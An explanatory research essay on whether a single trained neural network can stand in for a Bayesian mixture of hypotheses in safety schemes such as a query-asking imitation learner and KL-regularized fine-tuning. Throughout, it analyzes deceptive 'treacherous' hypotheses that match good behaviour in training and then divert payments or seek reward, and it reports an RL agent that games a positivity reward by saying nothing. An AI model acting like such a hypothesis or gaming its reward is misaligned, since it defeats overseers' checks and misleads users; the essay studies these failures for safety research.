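# Whether a single trained network can be treated as an implicit mixture of hypotheses

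## What does a single trained network lack that a mixture of hypotheses has?

Any finite set of training examples fits more than one rule. A Bayesian learner therefore keeps many candidate rules, gives each a weight, updates the weights as evidence arrives, and predicts with the weighted average. Some proposals for safe AI assume a learner of this kind, which acts when its plausible rules agree and otherwise queries a trusted person for the right answer. For certain learners of this type, researchers have proved limits on the harm a bad rule can do.

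Widely used AI systems have no such list. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training produces one setting of them. Whether anything in or around a single network could replace the list depends on what the list provides.

### Weights, updates and mixtures

A hypothesis, in this setting, is a complete rule: it assigns probabilities to outputs for every input, including inputs that never occur in training. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study a program that learns to imitate a person. Their hypotheses are policies, functions that take the entire history so far and return probabilities for the person's next action. Each policy starts with a prior weight, a positive number for its plausibility before any evidence, and the prior weights sum to one. Evidence turns prior weights into posterior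 weights:

posterior weight of h ∝ (prior weight of h) × (product of the probabilities h gave to each observed action)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; rescaling then makes the posterior weights sum to one. To predict, the mixture multiplies each hypothesis's probability for an output by that hypothesis's posterior weight and adds the results.

Suppose a learner with three hypotheses has to predict whether a manager will approve a payment. It has watched the manager approve two domestic payments.

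| Hypothesis | Chance of approval, domestic | Chance of approval, unknown foreign account | Prior weight | Prior × probability of two approvals | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 × 0.81 = 0.324 | 0.55 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.100 | 0.17 |
| Diverting | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.20 × 0.81 = 0.162 | 0.28 |

The mixture's forecast for the next domestic payment rises from 0.74 to 0.83. After eighteen more approvals, Coin toss's weight is below one part in 100,000, while Careful has two thirds of the weight and Diverting has one third. The ratio between Careful and Diverting has stayed at two to one throughout because both gave every observed approval the same probability, and no number of domestic payments will change it.

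Then a request arrives to pay an unknown foreign account. Careful assigns approval a probability of 0.1, and Diverting assigns it 0.9. A learner that holds both hypotheses can compare these probabilities and ask the manager before any money moves. A learner that kept only the hypothesis with the higher prior weight would answer 0.1, which happens to be cautious. If the prior weights had been swapped, it would have answered 0.9, with no indication that an equally accurate rule forbade the payment.

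Diverting is a toy version of a deceptive hypothesis, a rule that predicts well during training in order to act differently later. Such a rule matches the good ones on all past data, so past data cannot lower its weight relative to theirs. Only a comparison with a rival on an input where their predictions differ can expose it. Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, considers a learner that gives an output only when its leading hypotheses agree. If one of them is benign and always correct, a malign one can only agree with it or block the output.

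### What training returns

On paper, the weighted average exists for neural networks too. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, treat each setting w of a network's parameters as one hypothesis. With D for the training data, x for an input and y for an output, the mixture's prediction is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The integral replaces a sum because the possible settings form a continuum. For a modern network nobody can compute it exactly.

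Training a network takes much less computation than updating a mixture of hypotheses. The usual method, gradient descent, starts from a random setting of the parameters, measures the network's error on examples (the loss), moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The loss is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answers, often with a penalty on large parameters. Because the logarithm turns the product in the update rule into a sum, the loss with this penalty equals the negative logarithm of the posterior, up to scale and a constant, for a prior that favours small parameters. The setting with the lowest loss is therefore the one with the highest posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Gradient descent may not reach that setting, because it follows the local slope,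 but it still produces a single setting of the parameters.

Wilson and Izmailov describe ordinary training as a crude form of Bayesian inference that replaces the whole posterior with a single spike at the chosen setting. With that replacement, the integral reduces to the prediction of one hypothesis. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) says this loses little when the posterior has a single peak and most of its mass lies close by. Wilson and Izmailov argue that modern networks usually don't meet these conditions, because the data leave the parameters badly underdetermined, and different settings that fit equally well amount to different explanations of the data. If they are right, rival hypotheses of the kind the payment example needed do exist for real networks, but training returns only one setting and leaves the rivals out.

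In practice, each training step uses a small random batch of examples, which adds noise. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out the standard analysis, in which training with small steps and small batches behaves, under some assumptions about the noise, like a sampler that visits settings in proportion to a tempered posterior (one that has been made flatter or more peaked). Noise-free descent is the limit at zero temperature. On this reading, a finished network is a random draw from the posterior instead of its peak, but it is still only one setting, however probable the others were.

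The same issue came up in 2021, when Michael Cohen announced the imitation result in a post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, sketched a simplified learner that queries the person it imitates whenever malign hypotheses could change the prediction. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that the sketch settled how many queries a Bayesian learner needs when that person is deterministic. But searching for a neural network seemed to him analogous to searching for a MAP estimate, and he expected efficient algorithms in general to run one hypothesis most of the time. A safety method that compares hypotheses would then multiply the computation needed for every prediction. He put the factor at ε/δ, where ε is the largest total prior weight that malign hypotheses might have and δ is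 the smallest that the true one might have. He also gave significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 (about 10^30) or more, which would require more computation than any computer could perform.

Kosoy replied that efficient algorithms surely do not run every hypothesis but can probably weigh several plausible ones. She argued that a malign hypothesis is itself an efficient algorithm, and that to attack at the right moment it must represent both its own false prediction and the world it is attacking. Christiano doubted that this helps, because nobody knew how to write such an algorithm down. He added that a malign hypothesis might need only a short list of alternatives, or deductions about the space of hypotheses, while a safe learner needs a distribution broad enough to include the truth. Kosoy answered that the learner need not find every hypothesis as long as it does not miss the true one,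 and she called her views on neural networks speculation.

Neither of them offered a proof. Kosoy's argument makes it plausible that one efficient computation can contain several alternatives, but it doesn't show how to extract them. The malign hypothesis in her example still gives one set of probabilities for each input, and an overseer sees only those. Some of her practical suggestions also require more than one network. One was to train a population of networks from random starting points. Another was to train, for each prediction, a second model that gives the opposite answer, and to compare how quickly it converges or how large its parameters grow.

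### Two meanings of "hypothesis"

Discussions of language models use the word "hypothesis" in two senses, and switching between them makes a single network seem more like a mixture than it is.

A language model predicts how a text continues. Given an unsigned letter about a lease, a good predictor allows for a lawyer and for a tenant as the author, and leans towards one of them as the wording gives clues. Each of these is a guess about who or what produced the present text. With z for the author, such a prediction has the form

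p(y | x, w) = Σ p(z | x, w) p(y | x, z, w), summed over authors z

This is a weighted average whose weights shift with the evidence in the letter, but the same w appears in every term. One setting of the parameters determines both the probability of each author and what each author would write next. By Cohen and colleagues' definition, the whole formula is one hypothesis. Their policies take the full history as input, so any inference about authors happens inside a policy.

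A hypothesis can also mean a rule for generalizing from the training data, in which case the sum runs over different values of w. Two networks might assign the same probabilities to lawyer and tenant for every letter in the training set, yet write quite different things when a letter has a later date than any they have seen. Guarantees against deceptive hypotheses concern rules in this sense. A network that assigns equal probability to two authors may have no competing rule for generalizing, and a deceptive network could weigh authors correctly until it acts deceptively.

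### Uncertainty, and the price of an ensemble

Machine learning research makes a related distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives an introduction to it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing predicted, and more data cannot remove it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of training yields a better forecast of heads than 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could remove. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) points out that, in the integral above, p(y | x, w) represents the aleatoric part and the posterior p(w | D) represents the epistemic part. Training that returns a single w therefore keeps the aleatoric part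 but loses the epistemic part.

Researchers define "epistemic" uncertainty in incompatible ways. *Position* (2025) considers a case in which only two models remain possible and each is certain of its answer. Epistemic uncertainty can be at its maximum here if it means disagreement between the models' predictions, but it is close to zero if it depends on how many models remain. A learner deciding whether to query needs the measure based on disagreement, because two surviving hypotheses are enough for a disaster if they differ on whether to send the money.

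In the payment example, the mixture puts two thirds of its weight on Careful and one third on Diverting, which gives the foreign payment a 0.37 chance of approval. Entropy measures the spread of a probability distribution, and for a choice between two outcomes it runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (a fair coin). The mixture's entropy is 0.95 bits. Each rule on its own has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.48 bits of the mixture's entropy come from the disagreement between the rules. A single network that outputs 0.37 for the same request also has an entropy of 0.95 bits, but it has no second rule, so none of that entropy can be attributed to disagreement. If sampled a hundred times, the network would output "approve" about 37 times. This spread is within-model output variance, the variation in the answers of one fixed model, and it looks the same as the mixture's uncertainty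 to an observer who sees only the answers.

The direct remedy is to train several networks separately on the same task and compare or average their predictions. Such an ensemble approximates the integral with a handful of settings, and Wilson and Izmailov found that it can give a better approximation than standard Bayesian methods. It works only if the members differ, because, as *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) notes, two networks that fit the data equally well and compute similar functions are largely redundant.

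The obvious drawback of an ensemble is the extra memory and compute it needs. Every member has its own full set of parameters, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of members, as *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) observes. Demski considers a version for safety in which developers run the training process 100 times with different starting points and settings and require the results to agree, which makes everything about 100 times slower. Developers would need around ten runs if one in ten yields a safe system, and around 10,000 if one in 10,000 does. These figures assume that each run has an independent chance of turning out safe, which Demski thinks is probably far from true. If the training method leads to Diverting once, it may well do so every time, and then all 100 networks will approve the foreign payment.

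Researchers have proposed several substitutes for a mixture's hypotheses within a single network, which would at least save computation. Dropout randomly switches off units during training, and each pattern of surviving units forms a subnetwork that can make its own prediction. Researchers can also extract distinct submodels from a trained network by applying masks, adding small sets of parameters or training it briefly again. Circuits, sets of components that together carry out one identifiable computation, may coexist in a network and support different answers, for instance when one has memorized the examples and another applies a general rule. A language model can simulate many personas, characters or types of author whose continuations of the same text differ. Semantic entropy groups a model's sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups, without access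 to the network's interior.

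## What must the hypotheses provide for the guarantee to hold?

Dropout subnetworks, personas and the other candidates can replace a list of hypotheses only if they have the properties of that list that the proofs use. The imitation learner of Cohen and colleagues is a good example because its rule for acting is short and it is easy to see where the proofs use each property of the hypotheses.

### How the imitator acts

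The program imitates a person, the demonstrator, in an environment that never restarts. In earlier theory, the program could start over after a mistake, but here it cannot. At each step it either picks an action itself or queries the demonstrator, who then picks the action.

The program updates its posterior weights only on steps where the demonstrator chose the action, because the imitator's own choices are not evidence about the demonstrator.

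Next it forms a top set, the policies it will take seriously. It ranks all policies by posterior weight and keeps a policy if

weight of the policy ≥ α × (total weight of that policy and all those ranked above it)

The designers choose α, a number between 0 and 1. A smaller α lets in more policies, though never more than 1/α of them.

For each action a, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives it:

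P(imitator picks a) = minimum of P(a | h) over the top set

If the policies disagree, these minimums add up to less than one, and the imitator spends the leftover probability on a query:

P(query) = 1 − (sum of the minimums over all actions)

Suppose there are two actions, a and b, and b is harmful. There are also three hypotheses. The hypothesis with the most weight is bad, and the one with the least weight is true.

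| | Posterior weight | Probability of a | Probability of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| True | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Weighted average | | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With α at 0.05, all three hypotheses are in the top set. True is ranked last, but its weight of 0.1 is above the required 0.05. A learner that sampled from the average would take the harmful action, b, about 60% of the time. Under the minimum rule, the learner takes b with probability 0.01 and queries the demonstrator with probability 0.98. The demonstrator picks b in 1% of queries, so the total probability of b is 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0198, just under twice the demonstrator's own rate.

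The answer to the query then changes the weights. If the demonstrator picks a, Bad falls from 0.6 to 0.015 and drops out of the top set, while True rises from 0.1 to 0.25. The next time the same situation comes up, the imitator picks a with probability 0.99 and does not query the demonstrator.

Setting α too high would spoil this. At α = 0.4, Second would need a weight of 0.36 to enter the top set, so Bad would be the only policy in it. The minimum over one policy is that policy's prediction, so the imitator would take b 99% of the time without asking anyone.

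### What the theorems bound

The results depend on the true policy staying in the top set. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance it ever drops out, over an unlimited future, is at most α/w, where w is the policy's prior weight. If α is a hundredth of w, that chance is at most 1%.

The proof tracks the inverse of the true policy's posterior weight, which starts at 1/w. On steps without a query, this inverse does not change. On steps with a query, the action comes from the true policy, so the evidence does not count against that policy on average, and the expected value of the inverse does not rise. A positive quantity whose expected value never rises has at most a one in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. The true policy drops out of the top set only if its inverse weight rises from 1/w to 1/α, a factor of w/α.

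As long as the true policy is in the top set, the lowest probability any policy in the set gives an action is no higher than the true policy's. The imitator is therefore never more likely than the demonstrator to pick a given action on its own. If we also count the actions the demonstrator takes when queried, an action's total probability is at most (1 + query probability) times the demonstrator's. This factor is at most two and approaches one as queries become rare.

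The imitator may keep making queries forever, but they become rarer over time. The expected sum of the cubed query probabilities over all time steps is at most |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of actions. As long as the true policy stays in the top set, the imitator's action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's.

Two further theorems compare whole histories, and both require the environment and the demonstrator to respond to an action in the same way regardless of who picked it. The first shows that the divergence between the distributions of histories under the imitator and under the demonstrator grows no faster than t^(2/3) in the number of steps t, so the average per step goes to zero. The second shows that if a bad event would have been unlikely enough with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability under the imitator also has an upper bound, leaving aside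 the small chance that the true policy drops out.

Cohen and colleagues test the imitator on a toy problem where the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. A model of the demonstrator assigns each feature for each client a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹² (about half a million) models. A client quits once the recommendations clearly come from the wrong probabilities. Over 20 runs of 2¹⁵ (32,768) steps with α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator queried the demonstrator 486.75 times per run on average, and no client quit. Most steps involve no client, and a run calls for roughly 12,300 recommendations, so the imitator queried the demonstrator for about 4% of them.

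The theorems guarantee far less than this. If all the models start with equal weight, the formula above gives an upper bound of about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for the toy problem. The bound on bad events is also very loose, because the small excess at each step compounds over a lifetime. In the toy problem, it falls below 100% only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability of around e^(−6×10¹⁹) or less. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen was 75% confident that the bounds depend on the prior weight of the truth because of a weakness in the proof technique, not in the algorithm. For now, the most useful part of the guarantee is the step-by-step inequality, which holds exactly and requires only that the true policy be in the top set.

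### Why an averaged prediction is not enough

If Bad had a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.6, the average would give b a probability of only about 0.02. That may be tolerable unless another process searches for outputs that score well, because it can exploit any output to which the average still gives some probability. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in the fine-tuning of language models.

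Developers often fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts it to earn a higher reward. To keep the new policy π from drifting into strange behavior, they penalize its distance from a base policy β, the model that had only learned to predict text. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/β) over the actions that π takes. The penalty is therefore large if π often takes an action to which β gives almost no probability.

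In the example above, a policy that always takes b has a divergence of 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) from the true policy, but only 0.5 nats from the average. A penalty for diverging from the average would therefore hardly discourage always taking b, even though the demonstrator almost never takes it.

The theoretical result concerns a Bayesian mixture over all computable hypotheses that gives more prior weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis ν in the mixture, there is another that matches ν until some event first happens and predicts reward-seeking actions from then on. Its program is longer than ν's by Δ bits, roughly the length needed to describe the event, the reward function and a search for good actions. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν. As with Careful and Diverting in the payment example, past data cannot change this ratio.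 Once the event occurs, an agent can switch to a nearly reward-maximizing policy with about Δ bits of divergence, even if the demonstrators would never behave that way.

The penalty does not depend directly on how much training data the mixture has seen. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. This effect is extremely slow, because the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

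In the experiment, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, as the base policy. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A second model scored the positivity of each reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The agent's total divergence from the base policy was capped for the whole conversation. With a cap of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing as well, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. With a cap of 10 nats, the agent moved towards silence but couldn't always maintain it. In both cases most of the divergence occurred early, since Mixtral readily continues a pattern of silence once one exists. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the base model's conversations better than those of the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time.

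A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. If they are right, the agent stayed close to the model of human text but moved much further from human text itself. The experiment supports the claim that reward-seeking can amplify simple behavior to which a predictor still assigns some probability. It doesn't show that Mixtral's leftover probability came from rival hypotheses, because Mixtral is not an explicit mixture. It also didn't test the theory's premise that reward-maximizing policies are simple.

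Cohen and colleagues propose using the minimum rule as the base policy. If the true policy is in the top set, the minimum rule never gives an action more probability than the true policy does, so any agent within a given budget of the minimum is also within that budget of the demonstrator. In the example, this brings the penalty for always taking b back to 4.6 nats. Nobody had a practical way to compute such a base policy for a language model, so the remedy went untested. They think an ensemble may be a step in the right direction, but they hesitate to endorse it where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that its members cover all the relevant peaks of the posterior.

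The same caution applies to forecasts of harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A vote works only if the majority happens to agree with that member. They propose multiplying each theory's posterior weight by its predicted probability of harm, picking the theory with the highest product, and using its prediction as the bound. Suppose three theories with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 put the chance of harm at 0.01, 0.01 and 0.9. The third theory has the highest product, so the bound is 0.9, while the weighted average is about 0.10. For independent observations from a fixed source, they prove that this bound is valid once there is enough data, provided the true theory had some prior weight.

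### Three requirements

The proof for the imitator can be read as relying on three properties of the hypotheses: separate predictions, lasting weights and coverage. Cohen and colleagues name only coverage as an assumption, and the other two follow from how they define policies and weights.

The hypotheses must give separate predictions, which means the learner can evaluate each one alone on the same input. To apply the minimum rule, the learner needs the individual predictions 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, not just their average.

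For weights to last, a hypothesis must keep its identity from one input to the next, so that its errors lower its weight. Bad's weight fell to 0.015 after one answer, which was useful only because the same rule would have made the next prediction. If a method produced new, unrelated "members" for every input, the demonstrator's answer on one input would not lower any member's weight on the next.

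*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a method for combining k models without such weights. It assumes that s of the models are safe for a given prompt, but not which ones. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After R rejections, it returns no output. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, however one defines "unsafe".

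One test of consensus sampling used three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random yields an unsafe image a third of the time, but consensus sampling returned no unsafe images in 30 prompts. It gave no output for 37% of the prompts at R = 1 and gave an output for every prompt at R = 4. The test was easy because the unsafe source gave its own image a probability of one, and the other sources would practically never have produced that image.

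With s = 1 and R = 1, consensus sampling is the same as taking the minimum over all the models. Applied to the three hypotheses in the example, it would withhold an answer 98% of the time, and this rate would never improve because nothing removes Bad. Kalai and colleagues note that a single hostile model can force this outcome when s = 1. Their limit on how often the algorithm withholds an answer applies only if a majority of the models are safe and have overlapping predictions. A learner with lasting weights can start with one correct hypothesis among many bad ones and discard the bad ones as they make mistakes.

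Coverage means that the set includes a correct hypothesis whose weight is above a known floor, so that the designers can set α below that floor. If two more rules like Bad replaced True and Second, the minimum for b would be 0.99, and the learner would never query. Cohen and colleagues concede that coverage is unrealistic in many settings, because a computational model of a person will always differ from the person. They find it plausible that a close approximation would be enough, but have no proof.

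Given all three, an error always comes with disagreement. Suppose some hypothesis in the top set gives b a probability that is g higher than the true hypothesis does. Both hypotheses are in the set and the learner evaluates both on this input, so the minimums add up to at most 1 − g. The learner therefore queries with a probability of at least g, which is 0.98 in the example. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who took part in the 2021 discussion, described the method's appeal similarly, saying that the true model always has to approve. He added that a single network trained to ask for help gives no such assurance.

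Some guarantees for learners that ask for help do not depend on whether rival hypotheses disagree. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that mostly follows a standard learning algorithm and asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. The number of questions it asks grows more slowly than time. The proof relies on local generalization, roughly the assumption that what is right in one situation is informative about similar ones.

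### How many queries this takes

A learner could meet all three requirements and still ask more questions than anyone can answer if it has a large number of bad hypotheses that each err at a different time. A single bad hypothesis would not cause this, since one query can expose it however much weight it has.

Kosoy's sketch, in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, gives a count for a simplified case with two possible outputs, 0 and 1, where both the person and the hypotheses are deterministic. As before, δ is the smallest prior weight the true hypothesis might have, and ε is the largest total prior weight malign hypotheses might have. The learner discards every hypothesis with prior weight below δ at the start, and Kosoy assumes that any predictor without malign hypotheses is safe.

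On each round, the learner totals the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and of those that predict 1. If the totals differ by more than ε, malign hypotheses cannot have decided the outcome, so the learner gives the output with more weight. It also answers if all the survivors agree, and otherwise it queries.

At first, queries happen only when the two totals are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half of the remaining weight. After about log(1/ε) queries, about ε of the weight remains. Each later answer eliminates at least one hypothesis of weight at least δ, so there can be at most about ε/δ more queries. The total is of order log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, that is about 7 + 100 queries.

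Christiano expected something like ε²/δ² when the person's behavior is partly random. He feared that ε/δ might reach 2¹⁰⁰ because the models could be so long. If they are a trillion bits long, he argued, it would not be surprising if the intended model took 100 bits more to specify than an effective treacherous one. A prior that halves the weight for every extra bit would then give the treacherous model 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the intended one. A person who answered a billion queries a second would need about 40 trillion years to answer 2¹⁰⁰ queries.

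Cohen thought that the treacherous model was probably the longer one. It has to work out the truth and also work out when to depart from it, so the part that works out the truth should be a simpler model on its own. Christiano replied that a part of a program can be more complex than the whole, because a short program can generate a longer one and then run it.

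## Can the hypotheses behind a prediction be recovered from the prediction alone?

The minimum rule requires each hypothesis's own prediction, but a single network gives only one set of probabilities per input. The individual predictions can't be recovered by treating that output as a weighted average and solving for its terms, because infinitely many combinations of weights and predictions give the same average.

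Suppose a network gives two outcomes the probabilities (0.5, 0.5). An equal mix of (1, 0) and (0, 1) yields this prediction, and so does an equal mix of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). A mix of one quarter (0.2, 0.8) and three quarters (0.6, 0.4) also works. The choice of mixture makes a large difference to a learner that acts by the minimum rule with all its hypotheses in the top set.

| Equally weighted hypotheses | Chance of a query | Entropy due to disagreement |
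|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 bit |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.03 bits |
| (0.5, 0.5) alone | 0 | 0 bits |

The network's output fits all three rows, so it cannot settle whether to ask for help.

Complete rules can be split just as freely. Let h be the network's rule, q any other rule and ε a small weight. Then

h = ε q + (1 − ε) r, where r = (h − ε q) / (1 − ε)

The remainder r is a proper rule as long as ε q never exceeds h. The usual output layer of a classifier or language model gives every outcome a positive probability, so over any finite set of inputs and outputs some positive ε works for every q. For example, a network that takes a harmful action with probability 0.01 can be written as a mixture in which a component that always takes that action has weight 0.01. A language model can be split into a well-behaved and an ill-behaved part for the same reason. Because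 many other splits give the same predictions, calling a network a mixture of Careful and Diverting is not very informative unless something other than the predictions determines the components.

### What a second toss adds

Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the loss of information with a coin. A Bayesian learner averages over its hypotheses about the coin's bias, so it gives heads a probability of 1/2 both when it is certain that the coin is fair and when it considers every possible bias equally likely.

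*The Neural Testbed* (2021) gives a starker example with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other either always lands heads or always lands tails, with even odds. For one toss, both coins give heads a probability of 1/2. For two tosses, the fair coin gives two heads a probability of 1/4, while the other gives 1/2, because a first head guarantees the second. The coins therefore have the same marginal predictions, which each cover a single outcome, but different joint predictions, which cover several outcomes together.

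In *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021), one agent believes that a coin lands heads two thirds of the time, and another believes with probability 2/3 that it always does and with probability 1/3 that it never does. Both expect tails on the next toss with probability 1/3, so that prediction alone can't distinguish their beliefs. Their predictions differ for longer sequences, and the gap widens with more tosses. For ten tails in a row, the first agent's probability is one in 59,049 and the second's is still 1/3. A gambler who shares the second agent's beliefs, wins on heads and can also choose a fair coin should therefore try the unknown coin first, keep it if it lands heads and otherwise switch to the fair one.

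Two tosses of the same coin are not always enough to identify a mixture of coins. An equal mix of coins with biases 0.6 and 0.4 gives a probability of 0.5 for heads on one toss and 0.26 for heads on both. A mix with weight 0.2 on a bias of 0.7 and weight 0.8 on a bias of 0.45 gives the same probabilities. The mixtures first differ at three tosses, where the probabilities of three heads are 0.1400 and 0.1415. In *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) prove that the joint distribution of 2m − 1 draws from the same component always determines the components and weights of a mixture with m components, among mixtures of at most m components. For some mixtures, 2m − 2 draws are too few.

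This result concerns exact probabilities. An observer who saw only outcomes would need around 200,000 runs of three tosses to tell a probability of 0.1400 from one of 0.1415 with reasonable confidence.

### Which sequence predictors are mixtures

A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its probability, so heads-heads-tails is as likely as heads-tails-heads. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of heads and tails is a mixture of independent sources. It has the same probabilities as a process that picks a coin's bias at random once and then tosses that coin forever.

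The joint predictions also determine the distribution of the coin's bias. The probability of n heads in a row equals the average of the bias's nth power, and only one distribution matches these averages for every n. If the probability is 1/2 for every n, the coin must be equally likely to always land heads or always land tails. If the probability is 1/2 for one toss and halves with each additional toss, the coin must be fair.

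Exchangeability and a sequence that can continue indefinitely are both necessary for a predictor to be a mixture of coins. Suppose a predictor gives the first toss even odds and expects each later toss to repeat the last one with probability 0.9. It gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 0.045 and heads-tails-heads 0.005, but a mixture of coins would give them the same probability. Drawing both tickets from a hat that holds one "heads" and one "tails" is exchangeable, but the sequence ends after two draws. No mixture of coins matches it, because every mixture gives some probability to two heads or two tails.

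Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, imagine a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have reported their results and a language model generates the rest. The model's forecast for the next patient does not reveal its distribution over the drug's success rate. Long runs of generated patients do reveal it if the model's predictions are exchangeable, meaning that the order of the patients does not affect their joint probability. The success rate within each run then converges to one value, and the values across runs follow the model's distribution. Exchangeability should hold for a list of independent cases but not for ordinary prose, where word order matters. Falck and colleagues also tested language models for the martingale property, a necessary condition for exchangeability.

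De Finetti's theorem extends to pairs of inputs and labels. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that an unknown function from inputs to labels then replaces the coin's bias. This function is a rule for generalizing, the kind of hypothesis that mixture guarantees require. So a predictor whose joint predictions are exchangeable for any number of labeled inputs would define a real mixture of hypotheses.

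### Why a classifier has no joint prediction

An ordinary classifier takes one input at a time and returns probabilities for its label, without reference to any other input. Osband and colleagues give the example of a drawing that a network labels "rabbit" or "duck" with equal probability. This output is consistent with two cases. People might be split over the drawing, in which case a second person's label is independent of the first. Or everyone might agree on an answer that the network has not learned, in which case the first person's label determines the second.

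Multiplying the separate probabilities gives a joint prediction, but this assumes that the labels are independent. Every pair of labels for the drawing then gets a probability of 1/4, like each outcome of two fair coin flips, and the mixture has only one component. Another method is to train the network further on the first label and see how its second prediction changes, but the result would depend on the size and number of the training steps as well as on the network.

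Osband and colleagues prove that a predictor can score well on marginal predictions, which cover one label at a time, and still support decisions no better than random guessing. They also prove that a predictor that scores well on joint predictions, which cover several labels together, supports decisions that are close to optimal.

Ordinary training data doesn't contain the missing information either. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, consider X-rays for which a model gives a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half are clear positives and half are clear negatives that the model cannot tell apart. With one label per scan, the labels split evenly in both cases. If two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear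 ones.

Some researchers have tried to train networks to output a distribution over distributions directly. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows that the loss functions proposed for this do not reward a network for representing its epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

### Fitting a network with a list of hypotheses

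A researcher who already has a list of candidate hypotheses can try to use it to fit a network's predictions. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) do this for networks that predict how people learn concepts.

One of their tasks is the number game, in which a hidden program produces some numbers between 1 and 100 and the player judges which others it might produce. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, for example, 20 seems likely and 53 does not. The standard Bayesian model of the game has 5,084 hypotheses, each a set of numbers such as "evens", "multiples of 8" or "52 to 60".

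Lake and colleagues first trained a 30-million-parameter network to imitate this model, a step called distillation. They gave the network 100,000 synthetic games, each generated from a hypothesis drawn from the prior, but never gave it the hypotheses or their weights. On new sets of numbers, its predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with the Bayesian model's. They then trained the network further on human answers.

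To describe the network's predictions for a given set of examples, they look for weights that satisfy

network's probability of "yes" for x ≈ (1 − γ) × (total weight of the hypotheses that contain x) + γ × 0.5

The weights are positive and sum to one, and γ accounts for noise. The procedure minimizes the average KL divergence between the two sides over all 100 numbers, plus a small penalty on the entropy of the weights to favor explanations with few hypotheses. For the examples 8, 80 and 48, the Bayesian model puts 0.89 of its weight on "multiples of 8". The fit to the network trained on human answers puts 0.26 on that hypothesis, 0.24 on "ending in 8" and 0.17 on "evens".

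The penalty is necessary because 100 predictions cannot determine 5,084 weights. For example, an equal mixture of "evens" and "odds" gives every number a probability of 0.5, and so does an equal mixture of "1 to 50" and "51 to 100". Joint predictions would distinguish the two mixtures, because 2 and 52 are always in the same set under the first and never under the second. But the fit uses only the network's separate prediction for each number.

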